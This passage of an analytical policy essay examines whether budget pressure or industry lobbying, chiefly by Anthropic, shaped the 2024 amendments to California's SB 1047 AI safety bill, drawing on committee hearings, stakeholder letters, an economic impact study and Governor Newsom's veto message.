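The chairs of both committees said the budget affected their decisions. Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly committee, opened the suspense hearing of 15 August by saying the constrained budget "weighs, I think, heavy on us", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). After the Senate's suspense hearing in May, Caballero told CalMatters, "The budget had a huge impact on what we did."

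Each of them was talking about more than 300 bills, not about SB 1047. The Senate committee held 87 of its 341 suspense bills that day, about 25.5%, which was in line with the average. The deficit apparently did not lead the committee to stop more bills than usual, though it may have led the committee to trim more of them.

Wicks gave no financial reason for the changes to SB 1047. She announced "author's amendments to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to narrow the scope of CalCompute. Minutes later, she described the changes to SB 1233, a bill on spaying and neutering animals, as "cost saving amendments". Her descriptions were brief, and she did not mention the removal of the Division, so her silence on cost is only weak evidence that cost did not drive the changes. The label "author's amendments" suggests that Wiener proposed the changes himself, though authors sometimes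 offer amendments because they expect the committee to hold the bill otherwise.

The evidence that cost drove the amendments is strongest for CalCompute. The amendment removed the entire cost that CDT had estimated, and Anthropic's letter did not mention the project. But CalCompute already required an appropriation, so the Legislature did not need the amendment to avoid the cost. The amendment may still have helped the bill advance, because members who relied on the August analysis would have seen the estimate but not the appropriation requirement.

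On the same day, the Assembly committee held SB 893, a bill for an AI research hub. Members may have been reluctant to start public AI projects that the state could not afford, but the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024), the official list of results, gives no reasons. Bills can also stall at this stage for reasons other than money. LAist reported that the bills the Senate committee had put on its suspense file that month had a price tag and "may also be politically dicey".

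Removing the Division also lowered a cost that the analysis had named, but the rest of the August amendments do not seem intended to save money. They dropped the developers' fees, enlarged the Board to add expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and gave GovOps more work on audits. A committee concerned mainly with the General Fund would probably have kept the fees and kept the Board at its existing size.

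### What "excessive institutional overhead" meant

Calvin wrote that the Division was removed in response to stakeholders "who worried about excessive institutional overhead". This is the closest anyone came to giving cost as a reason for an amendment. "Overhead" usually means the fixed cost of running an organisation, and Calvin pointed out that the Division's main duties would go to an existing agency. The stakeholders could have meant that the state would be paying for an unnecessary layer of management.

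The context suggests that something other than cost drove the amendments. Calvin presented them as the result of conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders". Those groups would have had to deal with the Division, but they were not responsible for the state budget. He did not mention the deficit or GovOps's estimate, although a saving of several million dollars would have been worth mentioning when the bill had just left a fiscal committee. The July text had already placed the Division inside GovOps, so the amendment removed a unit within an agency, not a free-standing agency.

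The two meanings overlap because developers might have paid for the Division through its fees. A large office would have meant more rules and higher fees for them. The phrase therefore probably refers mainly to regulatory burden, and perhaps also to the fees, so it is poor evidence that anyone wanted to save the state money.

### What Anthropic asked for

In its July letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes, including eliminating the Division and letting GovOps raise the thresholds that determined which models the law covered. Anthropic argued that the Division would have a "broad yet vague" mandate to set standards in a field without established best practices, and no first-hand experience of developing frontier models. It also argued that the Division, depending on its "opinions or political agenda", might harm startups and independent developers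 as well as the largest companies. Anthropic addressed the letter to the chair of a fiscal committee but did not discuss what the Division would cost the state.

The request was part of a larger proposal by Anthropic that companies write and publish their own safety protocols, without the state deciding what went into them. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of a company's protocol would help determine whether the company had taken reasonable care, and so whether it was liable. The state could act before any harm only in limited cases, such as when a company lied about its protocol or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Because the state would not enforce detailed standards under this proposal, it would not need an office to write them.

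Much of this appeared in the August amendments. Besides the changes in the table, Wiener removed a requirement for uniform pricing of computing power and AI models, as Anthropic had asked. He also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), a threshold similar to one Anthropic had suggested. Neither change would have saved the state a noticeable amount.

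Wiener did not accept all of Anthropic's proposals. In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The bill still required cloud providers to check their customers and developers to report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic was also concerned that some of the Division's powers had moved to GovOps, which could now set binding requirements for auditors. Removing the Division had not settled the company's objection, which was to the Division's powers.

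Neither explanation accounts well for the survival of those powers. Writing guidance and regulations was probably the most expensive part of the Division's work, so both a company that wanted less regulation and a committee that wanted less spending would have cut it. Wiener kept and expanded it. The most likely explanation is that he and the sponsors gave up the Division to protect the functions they cared about most.

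People on both sides described the amendments as a response to industry, and none of those cited here mentioned savings to the state. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Wicks told the newspaper after the hearing that legislators wanted guardrails "while not stifling innovation and the economic growth that comes with AI". Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who still opposed the bill, thought the changes would "appease a couple of leading AI companies" and do little for academics and open-source developers. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the amendments with "additional flexibility and clarity", though they still opposed the bill.

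### What opponents told the committees

Opponents raised the cost to the state, but it was never their main argument. An industry coalition wrote to the Senate committee on 8 May 2024, two days after the ordinary hearing. Most of its letter was about vague requirements, harsh penalties and conflict with federal rules. Near the end, the coalition warned that the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars in a difficult budget year, but it gave no breakdown. At the rates CDT had estimated, spending would have taken two or three years to reach that level, although CalCompute hardware could have pushed it far higher.

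The coalition also complained that the Division's responsibilities were too broad. Eight days later, the Senate committee deleted three of the vaguer ones. The committee may therefore have made the May amendments to save money or to placate opponents, but nobody recorded its reason.

By August, the bill's opponents had almost stopped citing its cost in public. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) published a long list of objections in the week that SB 1047 went to the Assembly's suspense file. The list included legal liability, open-source development and the creation of a "totally new regulatory body", but not the cost to the state.

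In May, the coalition had also argued that the bill might drive AI companies, and the taxes they generate, out of California. On 12 August, three days before the Assembly committee's vote, the consultancy Encina Advisors predicted that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave because of SB 1047. Its *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which appeared on a CalChamber website, estimated that workers in one AI-related industry had paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023.

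That industry is much larger than the group of companies the bill would have regulated. Encina used the official category for research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, excluding nanotechnology and biotechnology, because it includes companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The category had 3,496 establishments and 111,259 workers in California, while Wiener expected the bill to cover only a handful of developers. Encina also assumed that every worker filed taxes as a single person, which probably makes the figure too high, since many married couples pay less by filing jointly. The study also contains at least one error, describing a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32% when it is 132%.

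Even if accurate, the $1.86 billion figure would be the revenue at risk, not the cost of the bill. Estimating the cost would require an estimate of how much of that revenue would leave California because of SB 1047. Encina did not attempt one and acknowledged that the potential loss was difficult to quantify. The state would lose nothing if no companies left, but losing 1% of the revenue would cost it $18.6 million a year, slightly more than the highest total from the Assembly committee's first-year figures. Neither committee included lost tax revenue in its estimates.

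Supporters replied in general terms. "Innovation and safety can go hand in hand," Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Anthropic's letter to Newsom is more useful evidence, although it did not mention the study. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" and would largely exempt smaller ones. This was one company's view of the August text, and Encina had studied an earlier version. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a mass departure from the state.

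### The Governor's veto

Newsom did not give cost to the state as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. His message of 29 September used the word "cost" only for the cost of developing an AI model (Newsom, 2024). He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models without objecting to its expense, and he did not mention CalCompute. His main complaint was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

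Newsom was willing to cite cost when he thought it mattered. When he vetoed a bill that would have created an unfunded grant programme, he called for discipline over bills with "significant fiscal implications that are not included in the budget" (California State Assembly, *Assembly Journal*, 23 September 2024). His SB 1047 veto message contains no similar statement.

The veto is better evidence of Newsom's reasons than of the Legislature's. He may have had no objection to the cost because the August amendments had already reduced it, or it may never have concerned him. His stated objection was to how the bill chose which models to regulate, which the amendments had not changed.
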